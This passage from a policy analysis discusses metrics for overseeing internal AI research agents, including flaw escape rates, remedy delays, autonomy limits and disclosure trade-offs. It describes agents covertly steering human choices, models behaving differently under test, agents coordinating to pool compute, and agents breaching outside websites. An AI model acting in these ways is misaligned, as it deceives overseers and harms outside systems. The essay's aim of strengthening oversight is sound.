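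The example also assumes that people act correctly on all 170 flags. Pistillo and colleagues define an escape as a flaw that neither monitors nor people identify. On a literal reading, a flaw that the monitor flagged and a reviewer dismissed wouldn't count as an escape. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10 of the 170 flags, 28 flaws, or 14 percent, would remain in the company's code, but the reported figure would still be 9 percent. A flaw should therefore count as caught only once somebody has dealt with it.

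### How a good score can mislead

People look harder when they know they are being tested. If the reviewers in the example caught 12 of the 30 unflagged flaws during a test they expected but would catch only three in an ordinary week, the true escape rate would be 13.5 percent. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate detection, and that AI models also behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can reduce the problem by planting flaws throughout the year without warning, as airport testers do.

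The choice of flaws matters at least as much. For example, 150 of the 200 might be obvious and 50 subtle, and the company might repeat the test a year later with a different mix.

| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Total escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 of 150 escape | 16 of 50 escape | 18 of 200 (9 percent) |
| Second year, detection unchanged | About 2 of 180 escape | About 6 of 20 escape | About 9 of 200 (just over 4 percent) |

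The company could announce that it had halved its escape rate without improving anything. An agent trying to sabotage research would presumably choose subtle flaws, and about a third of those still get through. Separate results for each level of difficulty would show that nothing had improved, provided someone outside the company had graded the flaws.

Nobody can plant flaws of a kind they haven't thought of, so a low escape rate is good evidence that a company catches familiar problems but much weaker evidence that it would catch new ones. The number of planted flaws also limits how precisely anyone can compare companies. If 18 out of 200 escape, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 to 14 percent, so a rival's score of 11 percent wouldn't show that its reviewers were worse.

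### Measuring the time to a remedy

Pistillo and colleagues also propose adding up three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In OpenAI's DNS incident, the third delay was by far the longest, so OpenAI would have seemed very fast if it had reported only the time from flag to review.

They suggest that governments treat an increase in the total delay as a warning, because it could mean that a surge of flags had overwhelmed the reviewers. But with quarterly reports, the warning could come months late. The measure would work better with a rule like the four-day filing, requiring a company to notify the government when its delays passed a set limit. Officials would still have to choose that limit, which should depend on what the agents can reach.

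A company can also shorten the average in unhelpful ways, such as letting agents close flags themselves, so the report recommends counting those cases separately. The average also leaves out any problem that the monitor misses. A company whose monitor caught only simple problems might report very short delays, since simple problems are usually quick to fix, so the delays mean little without the escape rate.

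### What agents may decide for themselves

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much decision-making has passed to agents by grading each kind of research task on the automation scale that Anthropic uses. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. According to their report, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reporting mandatory.

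They would combine this with the computing power that agents may use for experiments without asking anyone. Suppose a company lets each agent use up to 100 hours of one chip's time. If 500 agents could coordinate, they would control 50,000 hours, perhaps enough for an experiment that no employee had approved. The proposed disclosure therefore covers groups of agents as well as single ones. It should also account for channels that the company didn't intend, like the message board in the Hugging Face case.

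This differs from the figure Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, which is the compute that autonomous work has used. An agent could have used very little compute while having permission to use a great deal. A regulator would need to know the permitted amount to estimate the damage from a future failure, and the amount used to track the pace of automation.

The last group of measures covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a new model internally, or weakening the oversight of agents. Each company would publish or file a list of these decisions and report any that an agent made anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

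A signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have picked those options anyway. To test for rubber-stamping, the report proposes giving managers deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. This would be harder to do well than planting flaws in code. A company might approve only a handful of very large training runs a year, too few for a meaningful percentage, and an executive who discovered one fake would start looking for others. An evaluator might learn more if managers wrote down their reasons for each approval.

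### Trade secrets, attackers and the race between developers

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these disclosures. From a sudden rise in the computing power that goes to internal models, competitors could learn about a new system long before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to released ones, and the public after a short delay. They could also publish computing figures in a simplified form showing the trend but not the number of chips.

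Delaying disclosure works for facts that soon lose their commercial value, such as the existence of a model that is about to launch. It does less to protect a training method that will still be useful next year. Delay also makes safety information less useful, because a report published after a three-month delay might describe a model that employees had stopped using. Simplified figures can also make a report less informative. A company whose agents' share of computing power rose from 1 to 2 percent and one whose agents' share rose from 40 to 80 percent could both report that the share had doubled.

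Confidential reports avoid most of this by giving governments the real figures, but the public then has to trust officials to read them and act. Such secrecy can extend to the testing system itself. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary system for testing frontier models without publishing it. Neither officials nor companies had to release the results or even say who had taken part.

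Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* called the secrecy a threat to public accountability. The group's own blueprint would also keep companies' quarterly filings confidential, but the two aren't entirely comparable, because the blueprint would let the public read the federal standards, every company's safety framework, summaries on safety and oversight, and an annual report combining the companies' figures. The public still couldn't see whether a particular company's filing had worried the regulator.

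The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* puts more weight on publication and says companies should openly share information about trends and risks. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal centre for AI standards. All of these schemes need some spending of this kind, because confidential filings protect people only if someone has the expertise to read them.

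Disclosure could also help attackers, including a misaligned model that learned how its monitors worked. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can safely publish most of what they do to train a model to behave well, but should withhold details of the safeguards that catch violations. This distinction is sensible for public reports, but an agency that collected every developer's known weaknesses would itself become a very attractive target. Officials could inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, though without copies they would find it harder to notice when the developer's account changed.

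Charnock and colleagues also worry that a developer might speed up its own automation after learning that a rival had done so. They propose sending the relevant figures only to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements, and they consider the remaining risk minimal. But confidentiality can't remove the pressure to speed up, since Anthropic and OpenAI already announce how much research their agents do. Combined figures from so few companies would also help each one estimate its rivals' figures. If four developers averaged 40 percent, one whose own figure was 20 percent could work out that the other three averaged about 47 percent.

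### Reporting burden, and figures that companies learn to satisfy

The burden of reporting seems a fairly weak objection for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and safety documents that the company already produces. However, Charnock and colleagues haven't estimated the money or staff needed, and the scarcest resource may be the time of safety researchers who would otherwise be improving the monitors.

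One way to reduce the work of reporting is to match the length of a report to the change in risk. If nothing important has changed, the company can reaffirm its last safety argument in a page or two. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would instead let companies concentrate on their most capable or highest-risk internal model. Both methods leave the company to judge what is important or risky. An older model with access to the training code might deserve a full report more than a newer model that can only answer questions, but a company that hadn't recognised this wouldn't write one for the older model.

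Companies may learn to satisfy a measure without improving what it was supposed to show. For example, if a regulator tracked the share of agent outputs that people reviewed, a company could raise that share by dividing the work into smaller pieces and having people read the shortest ones. The audits that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would catch a false number, but they might not reveal this practice, because the reported share would be accurate.

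Bad publicity can also distort the figures. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining itself closely, because it would then have to report what it found. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes never penalising a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith. This should help, but a disclosure could still prompt an examination or stricter duties, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against examining itself closely.

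The best protection is for outsiders to choose some of the tests and change them regularly, which requires access the company can't withdraw. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's study of Anthropic originally included a check on how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give government examiners the authority to do such a check without the company's consent.

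### Agents that leave the company's systems

All four proposals would send information to governments, evaluators or the public, but none would send it directly to the owner of a website that an agent has damaged. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report safety incidents promptly to the government. The government might then warn the owner, but this extra step could delay any repair the website needs.

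The proposed measures could also show no problem during a case like the Medicare breach. The agent was doing research online for a test, so its run needn't have changed any figure for the automation of AI R&D. The delay Apollo proposes measuring would end once OpenAI had dealt with the agent, even though Services Australia's portal still had a serious flaw. A fourth delay, from the developer's first good evidence of a breach to its notice to the affected system's owner, would have been at least 29 days.

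Charnock and colleagues' list could cover these cases with a few more questions. It includes questions about which tasks internal models perform and which uses the company forbids, but not about which agents can reach the open internet or whether they identify themselves there. A developer could also report how many outside systems its agents had entered or altered without permission, and how many of those systems' owners it had told. It could publish the network addresses its agents use, so that site owners could look for them in their logs.

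Planted tests could also extend outside the company. An evaluator could set up an ordinary-looking website, arrange for an internal agent to post on it under controlled conditions, and measure how long the developer takes to notice the post and write to the site's contact address. A company might stop its agent within minutes and still do badly because its monitoring staff had no procedure for contacting outsiders.

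The Super Intelligence Force may address part of this gap. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that it is considering mandatory incident reporting, and it has until about February 1, 2027 to send Trump its recommendations. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials immediately told Anthropic to assist the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. Officials may never hear about damage to a small wiki, so its owner would need a written rule to get the same help.
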